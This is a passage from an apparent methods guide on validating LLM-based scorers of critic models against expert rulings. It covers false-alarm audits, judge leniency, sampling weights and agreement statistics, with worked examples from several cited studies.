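An automatic label recorded only whether an answer had repeated the altered claim, but the checking models looked for any factual error. If a model flagged an answer that had not repeated the claim, the flag looked like a false positive, even if it identified a different error. The checking models were thus comparable to critic models, and the label served as an answer key.

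For each case, a human adjudicator decided whether the label was right and whether the flag was right. An adjudicator can make the same two decisions for critiques.

| Label right? | Flag right? | Selvam and Ghosh's ruling | Equivalent for a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Another valid error | Real flaw nobody planted |
| Yes | No | Genuine false alarm | Invented flaw |
| No | Either | Labelling mistake | Seeded flaw named, but scored as a miss |

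In one case, an answer about lease accounting avoided the altered claim but attributed a rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the source passages attributed to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Grok correctly flagged the answer, although the automatic label made the flag look like a mistake.

Of the 25 apparent false positives in Selvam and Ghosh's audit, 22 were other valid errors, two were labelling mistakes, one was unclear and none was a genuine false alarm. With so few cases, genuine false alarms could still make up as much as about 12% of cases like these. The audit can't support an overall rate because Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer. A single adjudicator made the rulings and required strict support from the passages. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that a narrower standard would reclassify some of the 22 valid errors as artefacts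 of the set-up.

In Bianchi and colleagues' check, by contrast, about 17% of the flags were wrong. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the gap is a reason not to borrow a correction from another study. Researchers need to audit a sample of their own apparent false alarms.

### Scorers that accept bad criticism

Scorers can also accept objections that experts would reject. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model received the assignment, the student's program, the test results and a corrected program. The correction came from the same model that wrote the feedback, so both could contain the same mistake.

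Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (their specificity for false alarms) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (their sensitivity). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness, because a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92% of the time.

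In a newer study, Kim and colleagues had language models rate the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated independently. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the scientists had accepted about 89% of these criticisms on average, so a judge that accepted every one would have agreed with them about as often. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate whether Claude can recognise a bad criticism.

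Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, examined human reviews of 40 machine learning papers. Graduate students in the field found that 15.2% of the weaknesses the reviewers listed were incorrect or rested on a false premise, and that 26.4% of the reviewers' questions were already answered in the papers under review. Eight language models were given the same task, and their agreement with the students was only moderate, with kappa between 0.3 and 0.4.

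#### What helps

Agreement improved when the models in Ryu and colleagues' study judged each premise of an objection separately. For example, one objection might be "the nurses had the allocation list, so they could have kept frail patients off the drug and made it look better". It is true that staff who know the group assignments can steer patients, and that steering can make a drug look better, but false that the nurses had the list. A scorer that judges the whole objection at once may accept it, but is more likely to detect the error if it checks each premise against the report.

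When an objection concerns numbers or formulas, calculations can provide the missing reference. Zubeldia and colleagues checked numerical objections by running code and mathematical ones with a module that uses computer algebra. The module classified 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections as false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers. A panel of language models classified only 3% of the general objections as false.

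The adjudicators may account for part of this difference, since the panel may have been as lenient as the judges in Singapore. The mathematics module also belongs to Skepthical, the team's own reviewer and one of the twelve systems tested. Human experts would need to check a sample of both kinds of ruling to show how large the difference really is.

Combining several judges is another option, but a majority vote helps little when most judges are lenient. In the Singapore study, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

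The veto did much better at estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The researchers repaired many malformed judge outputs before calculating the first two figures. Before the repairs, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points.

The veto's errors nearly cancel out, so it can estimate the overall share of invalid items well and still miss most of them. At the rates above, it would let through about 310 of the 453 invalid items and wrongly reject about 250 of the 5,520 valid ones. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular objection is sound. Jain and colleagues also needed expert rulings to find that four votes was the best threshold.

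Their most accurate method estimates each judge's leniency and corrects for it. If *g* is the share of a model's feedback that is valid, a judge should approve this share of it:

*g* × (share of valid items it accepts) + (1 − *g*) × (share of invalid items it accepts)

Suppose that 90% of a model's feedback is valid, and that a judge accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones. The judge will approve 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75, or 93.9%, of the feedback. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to every pairing of a feedback model and a judge, using expert rulings on some of the feedback models to anchor the estimates. They could then use the judges' approvals to estimate how much of a new model's feedback was valid.

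When the method used expert rulings on five models, its largest error for the sixth was 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, and the researchers could test it on only six. Labeling the feedback from five of those models took about 200 hours of human work. Like the veto, the method corrects an overall rate and cannot settle an individual objection.

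### Correcting a false-alarm rate

Suppose a critic model reviews 100 controls and raises one objection on each of 20 of them, which the scorer records as false alarms. Experts read the 20 objections and find that eight are sound, which leaves 12 false alarms.

| | False alarms | Controls | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's record | 20 | 100 | 20.0% |
| After expert rulings, all controls kept | 12 | 100 | 12.0% |
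| After expert rulings, eight controls removed | 12 | 92 | 13.0% |

The 13.0% figure is better because the eight documents turned out to be flawed and so were not valid controls. If the experts could not decide on two of the remaining 12 objections, the researcher could report a range of 10.9% (10/92) to 13.0%.

The researcher should remove the eight documents for every critic model in the comparison, including models that missed the flaws. Otherwise the models' rates would come from different sets of documents. If controls are scarce, the researcher can repair the flaws, ask the experts to confirm the repairs, and have every model review the new versions.

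The eight real flaws occurred naturally, so they would make good additions to the seeded set once they have answer keys. But they should not count towards a comparison that includes the critic model that exposed them, because that model would start with eight certain hits. They are fairer in a later test of other models that played no part in finding them.

The experts should also read some of the critiques on the other 80 controls. The scorer recorded no false alarms there, but it may have marked invented objections as sound. Checking only the 20 recorded false alarms can only lower the count. If the experts read all 80 remaining critiques and found false alarms in six of them, the total would be 18 on 92 controls, or 19.6%. That is almost the same as the scorer's original rate, even though 14 of its judgments were wrong.

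## Collecting expert rulings that can serve as the standard

Errors in the expert rulings carry over into these corrected rates. If an expert wrongly rejects a sound objection, the objection counts as a false alarm for the critic model and, if the scorer accepted it, as an error for the scorer. Several of the checks described so far relied on a single person, often one of the study's authors, so nobody could tell how often that person was wrong.

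### Choosing the adjudicators

Adjudicators should know the document's field. A good graduate student with the answer key can usually judge hits, but anyone judging objections to controls should know the subfield. Kim and colleagues used only papers that matched the subfield of one of their scientists, who included 23 faculty members and nine doctoral students. Choosing documents to suit the available experts is probably easier than finding an expert for every document.

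Hiring non-experts is cheaper, but it may make the scorer look better than it is. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, which compares language models with human annotators on 20 datasets, including translations, summaries and dialogue. On graded scores, all 11 models matched non-experts more closely than experts, as measured by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field.

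The experts and non-experts seem to have rated mostly different datasets, so the experts' tasks may simply have been harder. On one set of yes-or-no safety ratings labeled by both groups, GPT-4o did about equally badly against each, with a kappa of −0.20 for the experts and −0.22 for the crowdworkers. Still, agreement with non-experts is poor evidence that a scorer would agree with experts. The models also matched human judgments better on text written by people than on text written by machines, so a scorer that did well on human reviews needs to be checked separately on critiques written by models.

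The person who planted a flaw is not the best judge of whether a critique found it. For example, someone who knows exactly what is wrong with the birth dates may treat a vague remark about bias as if it had identified the problem.

### Writing and piloting the rules

Without written rules, one adjudicator may credit hedged remarks while another does not, and the researcher will mistake this for a disagreement about the critiques. The rules also have to define what each ruling covers, because two adjudicators ruling on a whole critique may be thinking of different sentences. Kim and colleagues split each human review into single criticisms before anyone rated it, dividing the text at bullet points, words like "First" and "Second", and paragraph breaks.

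The order of the questions also matters. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged a criticism's significance only if they had already accepted it as correct, so they did not have to grade the importance of a flaw that does not exist.

A pilot tests the wording of the rules. All the adjudicators judge the same 20 or so critiques, compare their answers, and rewrite any rule they read differently. The pilot critiques should not count towards the validation, because the adjudicators have already discussed them.

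Changing the rules after labelling has begun takes a lot of extra work. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study of what speakers reveal about themselves, annotators had already labelled over 10,000 instances of text when an expert relabelled a subset under refined guidelines. The labels outside that subset presumably still follow the older guidelines.

### Hiding the critic model and the scorer's verdict

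An adjudicator who expects a particular model to invent flaws will look harder for invented flaws in its critiques. The rulings will be stricter for that model, so the scorer will seem too lenient toward it. Removing the model's name may not be enough, because layout can identify the writer. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers wrote every criticism as a claim followed by quotations and comments, while the human reviewers wrote ordinary prose. The scientists also answered questions about each AI reviewer, so they must have known which reviews came from a machine. A researcher who compares several critic models can avoid much of this problem by asking them all to use the same layout.

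When experts rule on objections, it also helps to hide from them, as from the scorer, whether the document is a control. The researcher can mix in objections to flawed documents so that the experts cannot assume every document is a control.

The scorer's verdict is the most important thing to hide. For an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

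For the main dataset, the overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's own labels was 40% when people worked unaided and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as two sets of labels match more closely, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those produced after people saw its suggestions.

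The suggestions also made people agree with one another more, though they did not save time. All five annotators chose the same label for 8% of GPT-4's suggestions without help and for 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. A researcher who saw only the 38% figure might conclude that the annotators were reliable.

These participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists may be harder to sway. But hiding the verdict has no downside, so there is little reason to risk showing it to them.

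The scorer can still help once the experts have ruled. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own initial judgments, and an expert then reviewed cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. The model had caught some things that people had missed. For example, it applied the label "vegetarian" to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

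Having experts reread only the cases where they disagreed with the scorer introduces a bias. Any ruling they change will raise the agreement, and they never find the cases where they and the scorer made the same mistake. The researcher can avoid this by mixing in some cases where they agreed, without telling the experts which are which.

### Getting two rulings and resolving the splits

When only one expert rules on each case, nobody can tell the scorer's errors from the expert's. Suppose two experts each get 10% of yes-or-no rulings wrong, independently of each other. They will both be right on 81% of cases, both wrong on 1%, and split on the other 18%. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (81/82), and the splits show where to look for mistakes. In practice the gain is smaller because a difficult objection can mislead both experts in the same way.

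The two experts have to work separately, or the second ruling may just repeat the first. If time is short, the second expert can rule on only part of the sample. Kim and colleagues did this for 27 of their 82 papers, and the FLAWS benchmark also used double annotation.

A third expert can then settle disagreements, ideally without knowing who ruled which way. The first two experts can also settle them through discussion, which often shows that a rule was unclear, though a junior expert may defer to a senior one. The automated scorer should never break ties, because its output would then become part of the standard used to test it.

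Leaving out the criticisms on which experts disagree distorts the results. In Kim and colleagues' study, about 11% of the ratings on criticisms rated by two experts were "incorrect", but the figure falls below 5% when the disagreements are excluded. A test using only the remaining criticisms would include few bad ones, and those would probably be the easiest to recognise.

The researcher should keep each expert's first ruling and short reason, even after a third expert has overruled it. Without these records, the researcher cannot calculate how often the experts agreed or check whether they moved towards the scorer's rulings on a second look. The reasons also make it easier to apply a different hit rule later.

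### Choosing which critiques to send

Experts can rarely read every critique, so the researcher has to pick a sample. Checking only the hits the scorer recorded is convenient but cannot reveal those it missed.

Suppose a scorer reads 1,000 critiques of flawed documents and records 300 hits. Experts check 60 of those hits and confirm 54, or 90%. They also check 60 of the 700 critiques that the scorer did not credit and find three hits. Correcting for the first check alone would lower the hit rate from 30% to 27%, without accounting for the hits the scorer missed.

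| Scorer's record | All critiques | Audited | Experts find a hit | Experts find no hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 300 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| No hit | 700 | 60 | 3 | 57 |

Using the audited critiques as they stand, the scorer's sensitivity is 95% (54/57) and its specificity is 90% (57/63). Both figures are misleading, because the experts read one in five of the recorded hits but fewer than one in eleven of the rest. Each audited hit stands for 5 critiques, and each of the others stands for about 11.7. The researcher has to weight the counts accordingly:

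- **Recorded hits:** 54 × 5 = 270 real hits and 6 × 5 = 30 wrong ones.
- **Critiques not credited:** 3 × 11.7 = 35 missed hits and 57 × 11.7 = 665 correct refusals.

The weighted sensitivity is about 89% (270/305), and the weighted specificity is about 96% (665/695). The scorer misses slightly more hits than it wrongly awards, although the unweighted figures made it look too generous. The corrected hit rate is 30.5%, so lowering the scorer's rate to 27% would have made it less accurate.

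The weighted sensitivity depends heavily on those three missed hits. It would be 96% if the experts had happened to find only one, and 82% if they had found five. How many rulings to collect depends on their cost and on how small a difference the researcher needs to detect.

Stratified sampling, which divides the critiques into groups and draws at random from each, ensures that the experts see enough cases of every kind, including rare ones. The critiques should be grouped by the scorer's verdict, critic model, and type of flaw. Critic model matters because a scorer may misread one model's style more often than another's, and flaw type matters because a wrong number is easier to match to the answer key than a conceptual mistake. Controls with a recorded false alarm and controls without one need separate groups. If the share of audited critiques differs between groups, each group needs its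 own weight when the results are combined.

Cases must be drawn at random within each group to show how common each kind of error is. Selvam and Ghosh did not choose the cases in their audit at random. It is also better to sample critiques of many documents than to take ten of the same one, because an expert who misunderstands a paper may get all ten rulings wrong. Kim and colleagues allowed for this in their main comparisons by treating whole papers, not single criticisms, as the units of analysis.

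### A thin check at Harvard

A small set of expert rulings can settle little, as a widely discussed study shows. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare 134 human reviews of 124 papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside scholars to comment on drafts. Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better overall in 100% of the pairs, while three former journal editors who judged ten randomly selected pairs preferred it 87% of the time.

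The 87% in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) comes from 26 of 30 judgments. If all 30 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 70% to 95%. But the judgments cover only ten pairs, each judged by three editors. When an AI review is unusually good, all three editors will tend to prefer it, so the second and third judgments on a pair add less information than the first. The effective number of judgments is 30 ÷ (1 + 2*r*), where *r* is the correlation between two editors' judgments on the same pair.

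| Correlation between editors | Effective judgments | 95% interval (Wilson's method) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70% to 95% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 62% to 96% |
| 1 | 10 | 56% to 97% |

The correlation cannot be exactly 1, because the editors would then agree on every pair and each side's vote total would be a multiple of three. Even the widest interval stays above 50%, so these editors probably prefer the AI reviews overall, though other editors might not. If all four votes for the human reviews came from one editor, that editor preferred the AI review in only six of ten pairs.

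The editors' judgments are even weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.5 judges reviews. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time, so it matched all 26 judgments in favour of AI and none of the four against. A program that always picked the AI review would have done equally well. Sampling by verdict could not have fixed this, since GPT-5.5 never chose a human review. King and Worthington could have added false claims to some of the AI reviews and checked whether GPT-5.5 and the editors then changed their choices.

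The blinding was good, because the editors did not know that an AI model had written one review in each pair. Their expertise is less certain. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays other commentators' doubts that the editors were specialists in the papers' subjects. He also objects that a language model generated the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and that nobody measured how well these matched dimensions chosen by people.

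Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, points out that the adjudicators did not have the original papers, so they may have been judging form more than substance. King and Worthington confirm that GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the reviews alone. They tested for a preference for AI style by rewriting the human reviews in that style, and Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage. But a reader without the paper can't tell a real flaw from an invented one, so these preferences are not rulings on hits or false alarms.

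King and Worthington separately checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. This result matters more for anyone interested in candour. Thirty rulings by subject experts on a sample of those claims would have been more useful than 30 preferences.

### When the experts are wrong

Even a careful procedure can produce wrong rulings. The human reviewers in Rust's clinical trial study missed most of the planted errors, while the best model found nearly all of them. Letting such reviewers decide whether the model is right may therefore seem odd.

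However, finding a flaw is much harder than recognising it once somebody has pointed it out. A reviewer who misses the problem with the birth dates can still confirm it in a minute when a critique mentions it. The answer key makes hits even easier to confirm. Objections to controls are more worrying, since an expert may reject a sound one just because it is hard to follow.

This risk grows as critic models improve. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. On correctness alone, GPT-5.2 did worse, with 86.2% against 92.3%. The experts may have wrongly rejected some of the criticisms behind that gap, but we can't determine how many from the ratings.

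Fairly rare expert errors can make a good scorer look bad. Suppose a scorer correctly classifies 100 objections, 20 of which are false alarms. If the experts misjudge 10% of each kind, they will miss two of the false alarms and wrongly reject eight of the 80 sound objections. They will count 26 false alarms, and the scorer will agree on only 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity will be 69%, although its true sensitivity is 100%.

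Errors in the expert rulings can also make the scorer look more accurate than it is. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and language models may agree because they share biases. If both find a confident tone convincing, they will accept the same false claims, and comparing their rulings will not reveal the errors.

#### Letting experts check

Experts make better rulings when they can test a claim themselves. One AI reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study objected that a chemistry program could crash when some of its training data were nearly identical. It quoted the line of code that solved the central equation and a warning from the software library's documentation, and reported that a small test had produced the crash. A chemist might not be able to judge this by reading, but could find out whether the crash occurs by running the same test. The chemist would still have to judge whether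 the crash matters for the paper.

Adjudicators need the full document, any data and code, and enough time to use them. Their own tests are more useful than a longer explanation from the critic model, which may persuade them even if it is false. If an expert changes a ruling after a test, the record should include both rulings and the test result.

#### Allowing "cannot tell"

When experts must choose between two labels, the labels don't record their doubt. Kim and colleagues told their scientists to mark a criticism "Not Correct" if they had even a slight doubt about it. This keeps doubtful criticisms out of the "Correct" group, but the "Not Correct" group mixes false criticisms with unclear ones and ones the scientist could not settle. If a researcher used those labels to measure false alarms, a scorer would be marked wrong for accepting a true criticism that the scientist had doubted.

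With a third option for undecided cases, the researcher can calculate the results twice, counting those cases first as hits and then as non-hits. In the sample of 1,000 critiques, suppose the experts could not decide about one more of the 60 critiques that the scorer had not credited. That critique represents about 12 others, so the scorer's sensitivity would be 85% if it was a hit and 89% if it was not. If the range is too wide to be useful, another expert can review the undecided cases. Leaving them out would make the scorer look more reliable than it is, for the same reason as leaving out the splits.

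#### Using flaws that a machine can check

Some flaws can be verified without an expert's opinion. A computer can recalculate a percentage, run a faulty program or search for a counterexample to a theorem. A researcher can include such flaws among the cases and have the experts rule on them without being told the answers. If the experts get 5% of them wrong, the researcher has at least a rough idea of how often they are wrong on the other cases.

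The automatic check can fail too, as it did for six of Mahmud's hardware modules. It also shows only that the flaw exists, so someone still has to decide whether a free-text critique identifies it. Experts who judge arithmetic reliably may be less reliable in judging whether a trial's conclusions go beyond its results, a question no program can yet settle by calculation.

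## Measuring agreement separately for hits and false alarms

After experts have judged a sample of critiques, four counts describe how the scorer's verdicts compare with theirs. Both verdicts are yes in *a* cases, only the scorer's is yes in *b* cases, only the experts' is yes in *c* cases, and neither is yes in *d* cases. A validation needs one set of these counts for hits and another for false alarms. Researchers often summarize these counts with a single number, and the same scorer can look excellent or poor depending on which number they choose.

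### What each statistic measures

| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | (*a* + *d*) ÷ *N* | How often do the scorer and the experts give the same ruling? |
| Cohen's kappa | (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ) | How far does their agreement exceed chance? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ | The same, for any number of raters and with some rulings missing |
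| Positive agreement | 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | When one side says yes, how often does the other? |
| Negative agreement | 2*d* ÷ (2*d* + *b* + *c*) | When one side says no, how often does the other? |
| Precision | *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) | When the scorer says yes, how often do the experts agree? |
| Sensitivity | *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*) | When the experts say yes, how often does the scorer agree? |

*N* is the number of cases and *P*ₒ is percent agreement written as a fraction. *P*ₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own share of yes rulings:

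*P*ₑ = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)] ÷ *N*²

Alpha counts disagreements instead. *D*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters differ, and *D*ₑ is the share on which they would differ if somebody shuffled all the rulings together and dealt them out again in pairs. With two raters and yes-or-no rulings:

*D*ₑ = 2 × (yes rulings) × (no rulings) ÷ [2*N* × (2*N* − 1)]

For two raters, kappa and alpha are usually almost the same. Alpha is more convenient when different experts rule on different cases. Neither shows whether a scorer tends toward misses or false alarms, because swapping the scorer and the expert leaves both figures unchanged.

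Precision and sensitivity do show the direction, and dividing one by the other gives the error in the total:

sensitivity ÷ precision = recorded hits ÷ real hits

A scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 60% records 1.5 hits for every real one. When sensitivity and precision are equal, the total number of recorded hits is correct, no matter how many individual rulings are wrong.

### A full check on hits

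Xi and colleagues ran one of the more complete checks of a hit scorer for their FLAWS benchmark. Each critic model in FLAWS reads a machine learning paper with an inserted error and returns up to ten excerpts it considers seriously wrong, worst first, rather than a written review. A length limit stops the model from quoting the whole paper.

The scorer compares these excerpts with a key, which contains the altered passages and any other passages that the alteration made wrong. It records a hit if an excerpt passes either of two tests. One measures text similarity:

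similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one excerpt into the other) ÷ (words in the longer excerpt)

Anything above 0.5 counts as a match. The program also compares runs of whole sentences within each excerpt, so a short quotation from a long passage can still match. The other test uses a language model to check whether the excerpts and the key come from the same place in the paper.

One of the papers studies reviewers who collude by bidding for each other's submissions. In the original formula, a bid doubled a reviewer's score for being matched with a paper. In the altered version, a bid adds only 0.1, which is too little to support the paper's conclusions. Grok 4 returned seven excerpts, and the sixth quoted the altered formula. The language model rejected all seven, but the sixth had a text similarity of 0.62, so it counted as a hit.

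Both tests check only the location of the flaw, so they are easier to score than studies that require the right reason for why it is a flaw. A scorer for those studies would probably agree less well with people.

#### The validation

Xi and colleagues first checked 118 inserted errors, two in each of 59 papers, and accepted 110 as real scientific errors. They then checked whether each of five critic models had found each of the 57 valid errors in 29 of the papers, which made 285 cases. Two researchers from a group of three, all graduate-level in machine learning, judged each case independently. Both saw a hit in 63 cases and no hit in 190, and they disagreed on 32 (11%). Alpha was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.80).

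Xi and colleagues compared the scorer with the annotators on the 253 cases where the annotators agreed.

| | Scorer: hit | Scorer: no hit |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hit | 62 | 1 |
| Annotators: no hit | 6 | 184 |

For hits, precision is 0.91 (62/68) and sensitivity, which Xi and colleagues call recall, is 0.98 (62/63). For non-hits, precision is 0.99 (184/185) and recall is 0.97 (184/190), which is the scorer's specificity. Percent agreement is 97.2% (246/253). Chance agreement is (68 × 63 + 185 × 190) ÷ 253², or 0.616, so kappa is (0.972 − 0.616) ÷ (1 − 0.616), or 0.93. Alpha is also 0.93, with a published interval of 0.89 to 0.96. Positive agreement is 95% and negative agreement is 98%.

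These are very good results. Six of the seven errors were undeserved hits, so the scorer recorded 68 hits where the annotators saw 63.

The same matching rule had done much worse in a pilot on 20 other papers. Manual inspection of 190 cases found 42 hits. The scorer caught 38 of them but also recorded 18 false ones, for a precision of 0.68 and a sensitivity of 0.90. Its total of 56 hits was a third too high. Xi and colleagues still chose the combined rule because each test did worse on its own. The language model alone caught 26 hits and wrongly recorded 15. Its total of 41 was close to the correct 42, even though it got 31 cases wrong.

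#### The 32 missing cases

The pilot and the main check used different papers, and one of the five critic models had changed. The main check also left out every case on which the annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hardest to score.

These cases can be put back without knowing the scorer's labels for them, because each label must match exactly one of the two annotators' labels. The scorer's average agreement with a single annotator over all 285 cases is therefore (246 + 16) ÷ 285, or 91.9%, compared with 97.2% when the contested cases are left out. If the scorer labeled half of the contested cases as hits, kappa falls from 0.93 to about 0.80.

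The effect on precision and sensitivity depends on how a third annotator would have ruled on the 32 contested cases. If all 32 were real hits that the scorer had missed, sensitivity would be 65% (62/95). If none were hits and the scorer had credited them all, precision would be 62% (62/100) and specificity 83% (184/222). Both extremes are unlikely, but the pilot's precision of 68% falls inside this range. A third ruling on each case would have removed this uncertainty and added only about 6% to the 570 rulings the annotators had already made.

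### Why rare false alarms need their own figures

FLAWS has no controls, so its validation covers only hits. The critic models typically returned four to nine excerpts per paper, and Xi and colleagues told the scoring model not to judge whether the excerpts were wrong.

Suppose researchers use the same scorer on 100 controls. The expert and the scorer both record a false alarm on two controls, the expert alone on three, the scorer alone on another three, and neither on the remaining 92. They agree on 94% of the controls. But each recorded a false alarm on five controls, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Positive agreement is 40%, because only two of the five false alarms recorded by each were also recorded by the other.

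A scorer that never recorded a false alarm would agree with this expert on 95% of the controls, slightly more often than the actual scorer does, but its kappa and positive agreement would both be zero.

The same gap appears in real data. In Jain and colleagues' study, judges typically accepted about 96% of the valid feedback and rejected about 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts on 91% of the items, but its kappa would be only 0.24, its positive agreement on invalid items would be 29%, and about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong.

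Kappa changes with the share of positive cases even if the scorer doesn't. A scorer with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 and a precision of 90% when half the cases are positive. When 5% are positive, its kappa is 0.43 and its precision is 32%. A difference in kappa between a set of flawed documents and a set of controls therefore doesn't by itself show that the scorer is worse at one task.

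*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticises kappa and alpha for this reason and recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the 100 controls, that average is 68%, which is a much better warning than 94%. But a scorer that caught nearly every false alarm and wrongly rejected most sound objections could also score 68%, so the two rates are more useful than their average. *Balanced Accuracy* also argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That is fair for flaws that a program can verify, but when the standard is a set of expert rulings, researchers still need to know how well the experts agree.

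#### What pooling hides

Combining the 253 FLAWS cases with the 100 invented controls shows how a pooled figure can mislead.

| | Hits | False alarms | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 253 | 100 | 353 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | 95% | 40% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 40% | 94% |

Every pooled figure looks good, although the scorer misses three of every five false alarms. Even pooled sensitivity is high, because 63 of the 68 positive cases are hits. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly trust this scorer to compare false-alarm rates.

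#### Which way the scorer errs

A kappa reported separately for each task still doesn't show whether the scorer is too lenient or too strict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes tests of a model that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the worked examples in its prompt were acceptances, it accepted about 82% of the answers, 20 to 30 percentage points more than the human consensus. Kappa was about 0.2, no better than with balanced examples. A reader could tell from this that the judge was poor, but not that it had become far too lenient. An equally strong skew towards rejection left the acceptance rate within 1.5 points of the consensus. A researcher who changes the examples in a scorer's prompt should therefore validate the scorer again.

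Judges that agree fairly well with people can also make lopsided errors. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests whether language models' answers respect human rights. With one prompt, the judge Fanar missed about 14 violations for every acceptable answer it wrongly flagged. The ratio was about 20 to one with another prompt and about five to one with worked examples.

Another judge in that study had a safety filter that blocked its rulings disproportionately often on answers that did violate human rights. Leaving out the blocked cases overstates sensitivity, because the judge never detected those violations. A critique of security code could trigger a similar filter, so researchers should report how many cases the scorer refused and how they counted them.

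### How many cases are enough

A scorer can make no errors in a small audit and still have an error rate that matters. For example, a scorer with a true error rate of 5% would get through 60 cases without a mistake about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, which is 4.9% for 60 cases. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer when the sample is not too small.

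| Cases without an error | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Only the positive cases count towards sensitivity. The expert found five false alarms in the 100 controls above, and the scorer caught two of them. Its sensitivity is therefore 40%, but the 95% interval runs from 12% to 77%. At five false alarms per 100 controls, researchers would need about 1,200 controls to collect 60. They can ask experts to rule on extra critiques that the scorer flagged, provided they reweight the results as described earlier. They can also write false objections and add them to critiques of controls, though these may be easier to recognise than those a critic model makes.

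In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of two senior biologists on 20 cases. The researchers put errors into descriptions of biological pathways (chains of reactions in a cell), then had their systems try to repair the descriptions. GPT-4o judged whether each error was still there. The biologists judged the same cases without seeing each other's answers or GPT-4o's.

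Alpha was 0.90 between the two biologists, 0.90 between GPT-4o and one of them, and 1.00 between GPT-4o and the other. With 20 cases, this means one biologist differed from the other two raters on a single case. GPT-4o matched the other biologist every time, but a perfect score on 20 cases is still consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to 14%. Dobrowolska and colleagues rightly call the exercise a "sanity check", but their claim that it provides strong evidence of very high agreement seems too strong for 20 cases.

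The second check shows why a good result on one task shouldn't be assumed to hold on another. GPT-4o had to decide whether a reconstructed pathway contained the reactions in a reference version. The biologists' alpha with each other was 0.93 on whether the right input molecules were present, but GPT-4o's alpha with them was only 0.41 and 0.49. For output molecules, one of GPT-4o's values was 0.35.

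GPT-4o accepted descriptions that named the parts of a temporary molecular complex but not the complex itself, while the biologists rejected them. It was stricter than the biologists about protein families, rejecting descriptions that named one member when the reference named the whole family, which the biologists accepted. This check covered only 27 reaction steps from five pathways, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between 0.93 and 0.41 is large.

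The 285 cases in FLAWS are not independent because they come from only 57 inserted errors, so ordinary confidence intervals for its results are somewhat too narrow.

### Comparing the scorer with people

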